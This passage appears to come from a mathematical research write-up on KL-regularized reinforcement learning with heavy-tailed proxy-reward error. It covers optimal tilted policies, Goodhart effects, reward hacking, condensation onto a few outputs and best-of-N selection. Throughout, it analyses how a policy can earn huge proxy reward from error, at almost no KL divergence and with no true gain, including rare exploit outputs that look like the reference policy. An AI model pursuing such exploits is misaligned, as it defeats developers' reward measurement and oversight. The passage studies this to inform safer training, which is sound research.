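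The KL identity used earlier explains why. Every distribution π with average m and finite divergence satisfies

KL(π‖π0) = λm − K(λ) + KL(π‖π_λ),

where π_λ is the critical tilt. The last term is zero only if π is π_λ, but π_λ has an average of 1, so the term must be positive when m is above 1. It can still be as small as we like. Since π_λ has a power-law tail, it is heavy-tailed, and Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies with π_λ as the reference distribution. Some distribution therefore reaches the average m at almost no divergence from π_λ.

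The greatest lower bound on the divergence is then λm − K(λ), or about m − 0.65 in Csiszár's example. An average of 5 requires more than 4.35 nats, and an average of 6 more than 5.35. A policy approaches the bound by following the critical tilt almost all the time and rarely producing outputs with enormous values of z. As it gets closer, the probability of these outputs shrinks to zero and their values of z go to infinity. Léonard proves that any sequence of distributions that has the required average and approaches the bound converges to the critical tilt, even though the critical tilt doesn't have that average.

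Now let X have this distribution and add an independent standard normal V. The critical tilt has a true gain of 1 and uses 0.85 nats, 0.5 for V and 0.35 for X. With a larger budget, no policy reaches the upper limit on average proxy reward, but policies that approach it have a true gain that approaches 1. The additional reward comes from error, which grows by one point per extra nat (1/λ points in general). Extra divergence therefore adds no true utility here, whereas it still adds a little when the error is purely exponential.

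Training with exactly β = 1/λ is also unreliable, even though an optimal policy exists. Extra error then adds as much to the reward as to the penalty, so policies with arbitrarily large average errors can score almost as well as the optimal one. An algorithm that only approximately maximizes the objective could end up with any of these policies.

The power of x in the density determines which of these behaviours occurs.

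| Error density far out | Optimal policy at β = 1/λ? | Optimal policy for every KL budget? |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−λx), alone or times a positive power of x | No, the objective has no upper limit | Yes |
| e^(−λx)/x² | No, policies approach the upper limit but none reaches it | Yes |
| e^(−λx)/x³ | Yes | No |

Statisticians call a family of tilted distributions *steep* if, as in the first two rows, the average goes to infinity as the tilt approaches its limit. *Maximum Entropy on the Mean and the Cramér Rate Function* (2022) assumes steepness throughout, which excludes the third row. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead limits its result on reaching a target average with the least KL divergence to averages that some tilt attains. Léonard calls constraints "good" if the exponential moments are finite at every strength, and "critical" if they are finite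 only at some. Good constraints are guaranteed to have a solution if some distribution with finite divergence satisfies them.

### Rescaling the reward

Multiplying the proxy reward by a positive constant c makes the errors c times as large, so their rate becomes λ/c and the critical coefficient becomes c/λ. If β is also multiplied by c, the optimal policy stays the same. If β is left unchanged, the effect is the same as keeping the original reward and dividing β by c. For example, when λ = 1, the critical coefficient is 1 and β = 2 is above it. After the reward is multiplied by 10, the critical coefficient is 10 and no optimal policy exists at β = 2. A value of β that works with one reward model may therefore be too small for another that uses a wider range of scores.

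Rescaling the reward doesn't change the highest possible true gain measured in standard deviations of V. For a normal V, that gain is λσ_V, and multiplying the reward by c divides λ by c and multiplies σ_V by c. To raise the limit, developers need a reward model with smaller errors in the tail relative to real differences in quality, or a nonlinear transformation such as a cap on the reward. A cap ensures that an optimal policy exists at every β, but it can remove real differences between outputs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent rewarded by profit. If developers clipped its rewards, the agent would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

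Developers could estimate the critical coefficient by sampling outputs from π0, selecting those with proxy rewards above a high threshold, and averaging the amounts by which they exceed it. For an exponential tail, this average is approximately 1/λ. Averaging e^(θU) over the sample is less useful, because the result is finite for any finite sample, even when M(θ) is infinite. Jonnalagadda and colleagues use sample estimates of cumulants to help choose the strength of their exponential objective, but they assume bounded returns, for which no critical value exists.

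Both methods require extrapolation. A sample of 10,000 outputs contains few events much rarer than one in 10,000. In the example, the policy at θ = 0.99 typically produces errors around 100, which have a probability of about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, under π0. A tail that looks exponential in the sample could become lighter or heavier long before errors reach 100.

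## What happens when errors are heavier than exponential?

If the error X has a heavier tail than an exponential, M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ, so no penalty coefficient β gives an optimal policy. Some policies then have an enormous proxy reward but almost no true gain, while others have an equally large proxy reward and a large true gain. When V is light-tailed and independent of X, a fixed KL budget leads towards policies with almost no true gain, while a fixed penalty coefficient leads towards those with a large one.

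### Weibull, lognormal and power-law errors

Kruse and colleagues put lognormals and Weibull distributions with shape below 1 in an intermediate class, with tails heavier than an exponential but lighter than any power law. Pareto-type distributions form a separate class. The table compares one Weibull, the standard lognormal and one Pareto. Its last two columns give the level t at which the KL per unit of reward, −log F̄(t)/t, falls to 0.01 nats, and the probability that an output from π0 exceeds t.

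| Error | Finite moments | KL per unit of reward at t | Level where this is 0.01 | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 1/2 | All; E[X^k] = (2k)! | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Standard lognormal | All; E[X^k] = e^(k²/2) | about (log t)²/(2t) | 3,700 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Pareto, index 3 | Orders below 3 | 3 (log t)/t | 2,300 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The first two errors have finite moments of every order, but the moments grow too fast for M(θ) to be finite at any θ > 0. M(θ) is the sum of θ^k E[X^k]/k! over all k. For this Weibull the terms are θ^k (2k)!/k!, which eventually grow without limit as k increases, however small θ is.

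With β = 100, a policy can improve the training objective by using outputs beyond the level in the fourth column. A larger β only moves that level further out. Kruse and colleagues note that analysts with limited data usually can't tell a lognormal, a Weibull and a power law apart. This doesn't affect whether an optimal policy exists, because the answer is the same for all three.

Weibull and Pareto errors differ more in practice than in theory. For a Weibull error with shape q, the KL per unit of reward is t^(q−1), which falls very slowly when q is just below 1. At q = 0.9, it falls to 0.1 nats only at a reward of ten billion, which π0 exceeds with probability e^(−1,000,000,000). A penalty with β = 10 therefore has no optimal policy in theory, but no training run would ever sample the outputs that cause the problem. For a Pareto error with index 3 and the same β, the KL per unit of reward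 falls to 0.1 nats at a reward of about 150, which π0 exceeds about once in 3.4 million outputs.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a selection rule exploits the tail with no advance information about where the extreme values are. The rule draws n values from a Weibull with shape q below 1, keeps the largest with probability c/log n, and otherwise keeps one at random. The choice's dependence on the draws, measured by mutual information (a KL divergence), stays bounded as n grows, but the average kept value grows like (log n)^(1/q − 1).

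With c = 1 and q = 1/2, increasing the number of draws from a million to a trillion raises the average kept value from 17 to 31, and the information from 0.74 to 0.84 nats. With Pareto draws of index 3, the information is the same but the average rises from 11 to about 490. Heavy-tailed Weibull errors can therefore make a limit on KL ineffective, but they need far more samples than power-law errors to raise the average by much.

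### From reward distributions to token-by-token policies

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends Theorem 1 to policies that write one token at a time, by giving each next token its conditional probability under the reweighted distribution of texts. It requires that each token choice have a deterministic result, which holds for writing because the token is added to the text, and that the average reward depend only on the finished text.

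Suppose one text of 100 tokens scores a million points. If π0 gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/10, it writes the whole text with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that writes this text once in 100,000 responses gains about 10 points on average, at a divergence from π0 of about 0.002 nats. It writes the first token with probability 0.10001 instead of 0.1. After the first five tokens, it writes the sixth with probability 0.55, and after the first seven, it writes the eighth with probability 0.99. The policy behaves almost exactly like π0 until it has written the first several tokens by chance, and then it nearly always finishes the text.

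Training might not find such a policy, because an algorithm that learns only from its own samples would never see a text with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ unless smaller rewards led it there gradually. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also argued that any extreme outputs that did shape the policy would stand out in the training data. The response accepted the criticism and changed the post's description of these policies from "impossible" to "difficult" to tell apart from π0, but still expressed worry about future training methods whose rewards humans can't inspect.

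Both assumptions of Theorem 3 can fail for an agent acting in the world. If the highest rewards come from luck, as in a lottery, the agent can buy more tickets but can't make a ticket more likely to win. Heavy-tailed scoring noise also doesn't matter if it averages to zero for each text, because a policy can't choose the noise.

### High proxy reward with any true gain

By Corollary 1, if the true utility V is light-tailed and the error X makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed, then along the policies from Theorem 3 the average of U can go to infinity while the average of V approaches a value no higher than under π0. This follows from Theorem 2, which limits how much the average of V can rise when the divergence is small. The result doesn't require V and X to be independent.

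In the earlier Pareto example, a policy gained 15 points of reward at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If V is standard normal, a policy that close to π0 can change the average of V by at most √(2 × 0.0003), or about 0.024, so at least 99.8% of the gain is error.

A light right tail only prevents the average of V from rising. To prevent a large fall, the left tail must be light too. If the left tail is heavy, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls more slowly than exponentially with its severity, a policy can lower the average of V arbitrarily far with almost no divergence.

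The corollary describes only some of the policies with high proxy reward. Suppose V is standard normal and independent of a Pareto error with index 3. Raising or lowering the average of V by 3 takes 4.5 nats. A policy can do either and also produce errors above a million once in 1,000 responses, which adds 1,500 points of error for another 0.03 nats. At β = 1, the objective is about 1,498 if V rises by 3 and 1,492 if it falls by 3. But the second policy could double the frequency of its large errors and score far higher than the first. Since the same change would improve any such policy, the objective doesn't favor any particular value of V.

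Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the policies with no true gain "not a unique optimal policy, just one family of high-performing policies". With a fixed penalty coefficient, they think the reward and the divergence will more likely both go to infinity, in which case the true gain might too.

They expect the true gain to vanish under two other training objectives. The first applies a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the average reward and subtracts the KL penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign before the KL term, but the argument requires a minus.) A policy can get arbitrarily close to the upper limit of this objective with a huge average reward and almost no divergence. Any policy within δ of the limit must have a divergence below δ/β, so for a standard normal V its true gain is at most √(2δ/β). All near-optimal policies therefore have almost no true gain. Applying the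 bounded function to each output's reward instead would remove the heavy tail, so this argument would no longer work.

The second is a KL budget. Kwa and colleagues offer a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once the average reward is large, the policy gains most by making the errors larger and lowering the quality of its ordinary responses to offset the extra divergence. They conclude only that the true gain is likely to be near zero.

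### A cutoff separates the two cases

We can test this conjecture by discarding outputs whose error X is above a cutoff B, so that an optimal policy exists, and then letting B grow. Let X_B be the error after rescaling the remaining probabilities. Assume that V and X are independent and that V has a lighter tail than any exponential.

Financial risk analysts have also truncated heavy-tailed models. Kruse and colleagues object that the truncation level "always remains somewhat arbitrary". Here we use the cutoff only to find the limit as B goes to infinity.

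#### Fixed penalty coefficient

V and X_B tilt separately at θ = 1/β, so the true gain is K_V'(1/β) for every cutoff B.

The divergence, however, goes to infinity. For any level a, the probability of an error at or below a under the optimal policy is at most e^(θa)/M_B(θ), where M_B is the moment-generating function of X_B. As B grows, M_B(θ) goes to infinity, because M(θ) is infinite for the full error. Almost all outputs therefore have errors above a, although the reference policy gives them a probability of at most F̄(a).

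We can sort outputs into two groups, those with errors above a and the rest. The divergence computed from the two groups' probabilities can't exceed the divergence computed over all outputs. As the first group's probability approaches one, the two-group divergence rises to at least −log F̄(a). We can choose a as high as we like, so the full divergence has no upper bound.

#### Fixed KL budget

Let θ_B be the tilt strength at which the divergence equals the budget of ε nats. We have just shown that for any fixed positive θ, the divergence goes to infinity as B grows, so it eventually exceeds ε. Because divergence increases with tilt strength, θ_B is below θ from then on. This holds for every positive θ, so θ_B goes to zero. The true gain, K_V'(θ_B), therefore goes to K_V'(0), the average of V under π0, which is zero.

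This confirms the conjecture for independent errors. The table shows both cases for a standard normal V and a Pareto error with index 3.

| Cutoff B | True gain, 1-nat budget | Rise in error, 1-nat budget | True gain, β = 1 | Rise in error, β = 1 | KL in nats, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 8.6 | 1 | 97 | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0026 | 394 | 1 | 9,997 | 35.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 25,500 | 1 | about 1,000,000 | 53.7 |

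Without error, a budget of 1 nat would give a true gain of 1.41, and β = 1 would give a true gain of 1 at 0.5 nats.

The true gain under a budget is close to V's variance times −log F̄(B)/B, where the ratio is the KL per unit of reward at the cutoff B. At B = 10,000, this estimate is 0.0028. The best policy raises V only while another point of V requires less divergence than another point of error. Near the cutoff, another point of error requires about 0.003 nats, so the policy stops raising V almost immediately.

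Other heavy tails show the same pattern less strongly. At a cutoff of 10,000, a budget of 1 nat gives a true gain of 0.0043 with a lognormal error and 0.0095 with a Weibull error of shape 1/2. At β = 1, the true gain is again 1 in both cases, but it takes 52 nats with the lognormal error and 105 with the Weibull error.

Developers who adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target are in effect using a budget. To keep the divergence at 1 nat in the example, they would have to raise β to about 380 for a cutoff of 10,000 and to about 25,000 for a cutoff of a million. Developers who leave β at 1 would get the full true gain, but almost every output would have an error close to the cutoff.

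### Does more optimization make the outputs worse?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study selection of the outputs with the highest proxy scores. They find that if the error is independent of the goal and has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and they call optimization harmful in this case. They estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors, selecting too small a fraction of candidates can be counterproductive even if the proxy is good. The smallest safe fraction they estimate is about 49% when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, and about 14% when it is 0.99.

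"Harmful" here means worse than milder selection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes in an exercise that selection with independent errors is never worse on average than choosing at random. An output with V = v passes the threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, and a higher v never makes that less likely. As selection gets stronger, the average of V can therefore rise and then fall back, but it can't drop below its starting point.

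Under exponential tilting with a fixed cutoff, lowering β or raising the budget increases θ, and the average of V, K_V'(θ), never decreases as θ grows. Heavy tails alone therefore can't explain the decline in true reward that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed. Either the errors depended on V, or training produced policies unlike the tilted ones.

When the error depends on V, outcomes can be much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which V is exponentially distributed with mean 1, so its minimum is 0, and larger errors tend to occur on outputs with lower V. In one version, an output with V = v has an error above t with probability e^(−v(t³ − 1)) for t above 1. Across all outputs, the error then has a Pareto distribution with index 3. Among outputs that score above a high threshold m, the average of V is about m^(−3), or one millionth at m = 100, so selecting for higher scores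 drives V toward 0.

In this example, policies with vanishing divergence still have a true gain near zero, but with β = 2 and a growing cutoff, nearly all outputs have errors near the cutoff and almost no value, so the true gain approaches −1. If the same V and X were independent, it would be +1. Tail heaviness doesn't determine the harm here. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in their construction a large error of a given size then implies a lower V.

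El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the average goal among selected outputs can go to minus infinity, even if the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. They assume the error's tail is thickest where the goal is very negative. The highest scores then come from the worst outputs, and checking the error's mean and variance would not reveal the problem.

### When true utility is heavy-tailed too

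Corollary 1 requires V to be light-tailed. Without this condition, a small divergence limits neither V nor X. When a commenter on the online post asked about this case, Thomas Kwa replied, "It could be anything". Utility and error could both go to infinity, either one could stay finite while the other did not, or utility could go to infinity while error went to minus infinity, all at arbitrarily low divergence.

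For example, let V and the error X be independent and symmetric around zero. For t above 1, each exceeds t in absolute value with probability t^(−3). Under π0, the probability of an output with V below minus one million and X above two million is about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. A policy that produces such outputs once in 100,000 responses lowers the average of V by 15 points and raises the average error by 30. Another policy, which equally often produces outputs with V above two million and X below minus one million, raises the average of V by 30 and lowers the average error by 15. Both policies gain 15 points of proxy reward at a divergence of 0.0007 nats, so the KL-regularized objective scores them equally.

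A cutoff on X doesn't determine the result either, because V now needs one too. Suppose the error X is Pareto with index 3 and V has the same distribution at half the scale, shifted to have mean zero. With a budget of 1 nat and both variables cut off near 10,000, the best policy raises the average error by about 350 points and the average V by about 45. If we instead cut V off near 5,000, the same percentile as for X, the best policy raises the average V by only about 0.001 points. The two choices seem equally reasonable, but the true gain differs by a factor of more than 10,000.

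The result under selection is more definite if V and X are independent. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that its theorem also holds with V and X swapped. If V's tail is sufficiently heavier than X's, very high scores come almost entirely from value, and the average error returns to what it was without selection. Kwa made the same point in a reply, but called the independence assumption "pretty unrealistic".

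Kwa expected errors in practice to have heavier tails than utility, because reward hacking often produces very high scores and most measures work only while people keep correcting them. Kwa added that errors might be smaller than utility if the reward model were as capable as the policy and developers kept updating it with new data. If very large errors dominate, the true gain depends mainly on how good or bad the outputs with those errors are, and we can't determine that from the tails of V and X.

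## When does the tilted distribution collapse onto a few outputs?

If a model can produce only N different outputs, the sum Z is finite and an optimal policy exists at every β. If a single output has the highest reward, the optimal policy gives it nearly all the probability once β is small enough. The tail of the rewards determines how small β must be, and whether this threshold falls, stays the same or rises as N grows. After the collapse, a few outputs hold nearly all the probability, so lowering β further barely changes the true gain.

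### Gaussian rewards and the random energy model

Physicists call this collapse condensation, or freezing, and found its thresholds while studying disordered magnets. Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, analysed a system with 2^n possible states whose energies are drawn independently from a normal distribution. If reward is negative energy and β is the temperature T, the states have the same probabilities as outputs under an exponentially tilted policy whose reference is uniform over N = 2^n outputs.

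Derrida finds the threshold by counting states. Suppose the rewards have mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected number of outputs with a reward near u is roughly N e^(−u²/(2σ²)), which falls below one at about u = σ√(2 log N). A typical list has many outputs at each level below this edge and none far above it. On a continuum, tilting would center the rewards on σ²/β. If this center is below the edge, the list has many outputs there and the policy spreads its probability over them. The center reaches the edge when

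β = σ/√(2 log N).

When β is smaller than this, the continuum tilt would put its probability on rewards higher than any in the list, so the few outputs with the highest rewards receive nearly all the probability.

For N = 10⁶, √(2 log N) is 5.26, so the threshold is β = 0.19σ. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the policy's rewards center near 2, and its outputs are about as varied as a uniform choice among 135,000 outputs. At β = 0.25, the rewards center near 4, and the outputs are about as varied as a uniform choice among 300. At β = 0.19, the center would be at 5.26, but only about one list in 14 contains an output with a reward that high.

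The KL divergence gives the same threshold. A policy's divergence from a uniform choice among N outputs is log N minus the policy's entropy, so it can't exceed log N. The tilt of a continuous Gaussian has a divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats, which equals log N at the threshold. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a more general version in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They show that we need roughly e^KL random draws from an old distribution to estimate averages under a new one by reweighting, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old. The N outputs are random draws from the old distribution, so they reproduce the continuous tilt only if log N exceeds the tilt's divergence.

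With a list of a million outputs, the tilted distribution collapses gradually. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates Chatterjee and Diaconis's exact bounds, which give a sharp threshold only if the log ratio of new to old probability stays close to its average. For Gaussian rewards, this log ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 KL). When the KL is 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million, the standard deviation is 5.3 nats, more than a third of the average.

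*Limit theorems for sums of random exponentials* (Ben Arous, Bogachev and Molchanov, 2005) lets N and the tilt strength grow together, for a broad class of rewards with tails lighter than exponential. It proves that Z stays close to its expected value when β is above the condensation threshold, but that its fluctuations are Gaussian only when β is above twice the threshold. For a million Gaussian rewards, these two values of β are about 0.19σ and 0.38σ. Between them, the probability is still spread over many outputs, but a list with an unusually high top reward can have a much larger Z than most lists.

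### Exponential rewards

If rewards are exponential with rate λ, the weight e^(X/β) exceeds z whenever X exceeds β log z. For z above 1, this has probability

P(e^(X/β) > z) = e^(−λβ log z) = z^(−βλ).

The weights therefore have a Pareto distribution with index βλ. If βλ is above 1, the weights have a finite mean, and each output in a long list has a negligible share of the total. If βλ is below 1, the mean is infinite and the largest few weights make up most of the total, however long the list is. For example, with λ = 1, β = 1/2 and a million outputs, the largest weight and the sum of all the weights are both around 10¹². The threshold between the two cases, β = 1/λ, is also the penalty coefficient below which no optimal policy exists on a continuum of outputs.

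We can measure the collapse by the probability that two independent responses from the policy are the same, which is the sum of the outputs' squared probabilities. This sum is 1/N for a uniform choice among N outputs and 1 for a policy that always gives the same output. Bouchaud and Mézard (1997) show in *Universality classes for extreme value statistics* that when the weights have a Pareto tail with index μ below 1, the expected sum approaches 1 − μ as N grows. For exponential rewards, this limit is 1 − βλ, which is 0 at the critical coefficient β = 1/λ, 0.5 at half that coefficient, and 0.9 at a tenth of it.

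*The Random Energy Model* (Malatesta, 2025) derives the expected number of outputs at each level of probability. By that formula, when βλ = 1/2, one output has more than half the probability in 64% of lists, and on average about six outputs have at least 1% each.

The exponential calculation also applies to the top of a Gaussian list. Near the edge, the number of outputs falls almost exponentially with reward, at a rate equal to the hazard rate there. Bouchaud and Mézard use this to find the threshold for any Weibull-like tail lighter than exponential. For a tail exp(−t^q) with q above 1, collapse begins at

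β = 1/(q (log N)^(1 − 1/q)),

which goes to zero as N grows, although slowly. Bounded rewards need far smaller values of β. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the highest ones are only about 1/N apart, and the policy collapses only when β is around 1/N.

### Rewards heavier than exponential

For a heavy tail, the gap between the best and second-best rewards grows with N. In a list of a million outputs, it averages about 0.2 for standard normal rewards, 1 for exponential rewards of rate 1, 29 for a Weibull with shape 1/2 and 45 for a Pareto with index 3. The exponential gap is the same for every N, while the Pareto gap grows like N^(1/3), averaging about 4,500 in a list of 10¹². Once the gap is much larger than β, the tilted distribution gives the best output far more weight than the second-best.

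The best output must also outweigh all the ordinary outputs combined. If β is large, each ordinary output has a weight near 1, so together they weigh about N. An output with reward t has weight e^(t/β), which exceeds N when log N/t is below 1/β. The highest reward in the list is near the level that π0 exceeds with probability 1/N, so for the best output this ratio is about −log F̄(t)/t, the KL per unit of reward at the top of the list. If the tail is heavy and the ratio goes to zero, the best output outweighs the ordinary outputs combined at any fixed β once the list is long enough.

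For Weibull rewards with q below 1, the threshold is β = (log N)^(1/q − 1), and Bouchaud and Mézard find that the collapse is abrupt. In the limit of long lists, the expected sum of squared probabilities jumps from 0 to 1 − q at the threshold, whereas it rises continuously from 0 for a Gaussian or an exponential. The jump occurs because outputs with intermediate rewards never have the largest share of the probability. Tilting increases their weight, but not enough to make up for how rare they are, so the probability moves directly from ordinary outputs to the best ones. With a Gaussian tail, it moves up gradually through intermediate rewards.

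### The true gain freezes

Suppose each output has a true utility V and an independent error X, with U = V + X, where X is exponential with rate λ and V has a lighter tail. Among the top outputs, V then follows its original distribution tilted by e^(λv), regardless of which output ranks first, just as it does under selection above a high threshold.

Once the policy has collapsed, lowering β further moves probability among these top outputs without changing their expected V. Averaged over many lists, the true gain is K_V'(1/β) when β is above the critical coefficient and stays at K_V'(λ) when β is below it. In the earlier example with 30% correct answers and errors of standard deviation 1, a collapsed policy answers correctly 54% of the time.

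In any one list, the true gain is partly luck, because it depends on a few outputs. With a standard normal V and λ = 1, the V of the output with the highest proxy reward is normally distributed across lists, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so in 16% of lists that output is worse than an average output from π0.

Derrida found the same freezing when he calculated how the random energy model responds to a weak magnetic field. The field adds a magnetic term to each state's random energy, much as V contributes to the reward alongside X. The average magnetization per unit of field is 1/T above the critical temperature T_c and stays at 1/T_c below it, even though the system is frozen.

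For other errors, the frozen gain depends on how close together the top rewards are. If V is normal and independent of X, the average V of the highest-scoring output is exactly σ_V² times the average hazard rate of U at the second-highest reward. The higher the hazard rate, the closer together the top rewards are, and the more often a small difference in V determines which output scores highest.

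The table gives approximate values for a standard normal V. The gains are averages over lists as β goes to zero.

| Error X | β at collapse, N = 10⁶ | β at collapse, N = 10¹² | Frozen true gain, N = 10⁶ | Frozen true gain, N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 4 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weibull, shape 1/2 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 7.2 | 362 | 0.036 | 0.0004 |

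With normal errors, the frozen gain grows like √(log N), where N is the number of outputs, so squaring N raises the gain by less than half. To leading order, it equals the same Gaussian model's gain on a continuum with a KL budget of log N nats. The frozen gain doesn't depend on N when errors are exponential, and it shrinks as N grows when errors are heavier-tailed.

With heavy-tailed errors, the true gain also falls when the distribution collapses. Just above the threshold, ordinary outputs still have most of the probability, and the true gain is about σ_V²/β. For the Weibull error with a million outputs, the collapse roughly halves this gain from about 0.07. If V had a standard deviation of 10, the gain would fall from about 7 to under 4. When errors are independent and heavy-tailed, weakening the penalty can therefore lower the true gain in a finite list, which can't happen on a continuum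 with a cutoff.

### Selecting the best of N samples

As β goes to zero, the policy approaches always choosing the output with the highest proxy reward. If it chooses among N samples from π0, this limit is best-of-N sampling. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) proves that the winner's average true reward follows the same pattern when the true reward is bounded and independent of the error. As N grows, this average approaches the highest possible true reward if the errors are Gaussian, the average after a tilt of strength λ if they are Laplace with rate λ, and the original average if they are heavy-tailed.

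They also simulated lists of up to 512 outputs with several correlations between proxy and true reward. In their main simulations with Gaussian errors, the true reward of the output with the highest proxy reward kept rising with the list length N. For Student t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true reward was still rising at N = 512, although the tail is a power law and theory predicts an eventual fall. The difference between the selected output's true reward and the original average shrinks like N^(−1/30), so a list of 512 is far too short for the fall to appear.

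These results require errors independent of V. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the rewards of correct and incorrect answers as normal, with different means and variances. If incorrect answers have the larger variance, their highest reward eventually exceeds that of the correct answers, and the probability of selecting a correct answer goes to zero as N grows. For example, suppose correct answers average one point more, but have a standard deviation of 1 compared with 1.25 for incorrect ones. By the paper's approximation, the best incorrect answer's reward catches up with the best correct answer's at about 3,000 samples. Every reward in this example has a lighter tail than an exponential, but the frozen policy is still worse than the reference policy if the list is long enough.

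### Why a long list can differ from a continuum

With heavy-tailed errors and a fixed β, the true gain in a long list is close to zero, but on a continuum with a cutoff B on the error, it is K_V'(1/β) for every B. On a continuum, outputs with errors near the cutoff include every level of V, so the policy can favor those with higher V without reducing the error. In a list, only one output has the largest error, and its V is left to chance. With a million Pareto errors, choosing the second-best output instead lowers the reward by about 45 points on average, far more than the typical difference in V.

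The two results come from taking limits in different orders. If the list's length N goes to infinity with the cutoff fixed, the list comes to cover every combination of V and X below the cutoff, and raising the cutoff afterwards leaves the gain at K_V'(1/β). If we remove the cutoff first and then let N grow, the largest error moves further from the rest, and the gain goes to zero.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's result can be used to estimate how long a list of outputs must be to behave like the continuous distribution. With Pareto errors of index 3, β = 1 and a cutoff of 100, the tilt has a KL divergence of 16.7 nats, so the list needs about 18 million outputs. With a cutoff of 10,000, the divergence is 35.2 nats and the list needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ outputs. Without a cutoff, however, a list of 18 million would typically contain an error of about 260, and a list of 2 × 10¹⁵ would typically contain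 one above 100,000. The largest error grows too fast for the list to fill in the levels below it, so no list is long enough when there is no cutoff.

The order of limits matters for lighter tails too. With Gaussian rewards, the tilted distribution doesn't collapse as the list length N grows at fixed β, but it always collapses as β goes to zero at fixed N. The transition appears in the limit only if β shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N) as N grows. With exponential rewards, the threshold doesn't depend on N, so both sides of the transition appear at fixed values of β.

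### Ties, correlations and random grammars

The random energy model assumes independent rewards with no ties. When rewards are 0 or 1, as in the case Dymetman studies, all valid outputs tie for the highest reward, so the exact tilted distribution doesn't condense onto a few of them. Condensation can still occur when rewards are correlated. Malatesta notes that the same distribution of probabilities appears in some models of magnets with correlated energies.

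*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) and *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) find this transition in a random model of language. The model is a grammar in which each of N hidden symbols, such as "noun phrase", can branch into any of N² ordered pairs of symbols. The logarithm of each rule's weight is an independent normal draw with variance 1/(2ε), where ε acts like a temperature. For a given symbol, the sum of its N² rule weights has the same form as Z in the random energy model. By the Gaussian threshold with β = 1, a few rules dominate when the variance exceeds 2 log(N²), or equivalently when ε log N < 1/8.

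Both papers find the transition at this value. Above it, the text's entropy per symbol grows with log N, while below it the grammar relies on a limited set of preferred rules and the entropy stays bounded. In the theory, N must go to infinity as ε goes to zero, with ε log N fixed, for the same reason that N and β must change together for Gaussian rewards. The transition looks smooth in the simulations because it depends on log N and they use only a few dozen symbols.

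These papers have only a limited bearing on reward tilting. Their model has random weights on grammar rules but no proxy reward, reference policy or true utility, so it can't show whether true gain freezes. More relevant is that condensation still occurs even though sentences share rules, which makes their total weights correlated. A collapse among outputs with correlated rewards is therefore plausible, but the value 1/8 depends on the number of rules per symbol and gives no threshold for β in RLHF.

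## What do these theorems say about a language model with finitely many outputs?

A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a length limit, so it can produce only finitely many outputs (a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁵⁹⁹ strings of 133 tokens). The reward therefore has a maximum, M(θ) is finite for every θ, and an optimal policy exists at every β. Strictly speaking, no reward on these outputs is heavy-tailed, so Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues doesn't apply.

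Even with finitely many outputs, the optimal policy can put almost all its probability on a few of them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if there are finitely many actions and the reference policy gives each a positive probability, the optimal policy does too. It concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few actions, but some of those positive probabilities can be negligible. In the earlier example with three answers, the plain and good answers have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ at β = 0.1.

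A bounded reward also limits what a policy can gain from a small KL budget, but the limit may be very loose. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within ε nats of π0 moves at most √(ε/2) of the probability between outputs, so the average reward can change by at most √(ε/2) times the range of rewards. If that range is a million points, the bound for a budget of 0.001 nats allows a rise of about 22,000 points.

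### Effectively heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa and colleagues answer the objection in a footnote. They call a reward "effectively heavy-tailed" if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The first version of their paper didn't require large values, but this requirement is essential. How large the values must be depends on β.

Suppose rewards follow a Pareto distribution with index 3, cut off at the highest reward any output can earn, and β = 10. If the cutoff is 100, about 1% of the optimal policy's outputs score above 50. If the cutoff is 200, about 91% do. The Pareto describes both reward distributions equally well, but the optimal policy concentrates near the highest reward only when the cutoff is 200.

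This can also happen without a heavy-tailed fit. Rewards could look normally distributed on every output but one, and that output could still receive nearly all the probability if its reward were high enough.

### How high a reward does one output need?

Under the optimal policy, each output's probability is proportional to its weight, π0(y) e^(U(y)/β). Let Z_rest be the total weight of all outputs other than y. Then y has more than half the probability when its own weight exceeds Z_rest, or, taking logarithms, when

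U(y)/β > log(1/π0(y)) + log Z_rest.

If nearly all the other outputs score close to a baseline b, log Z_rest is about b/β, and the condition becomes

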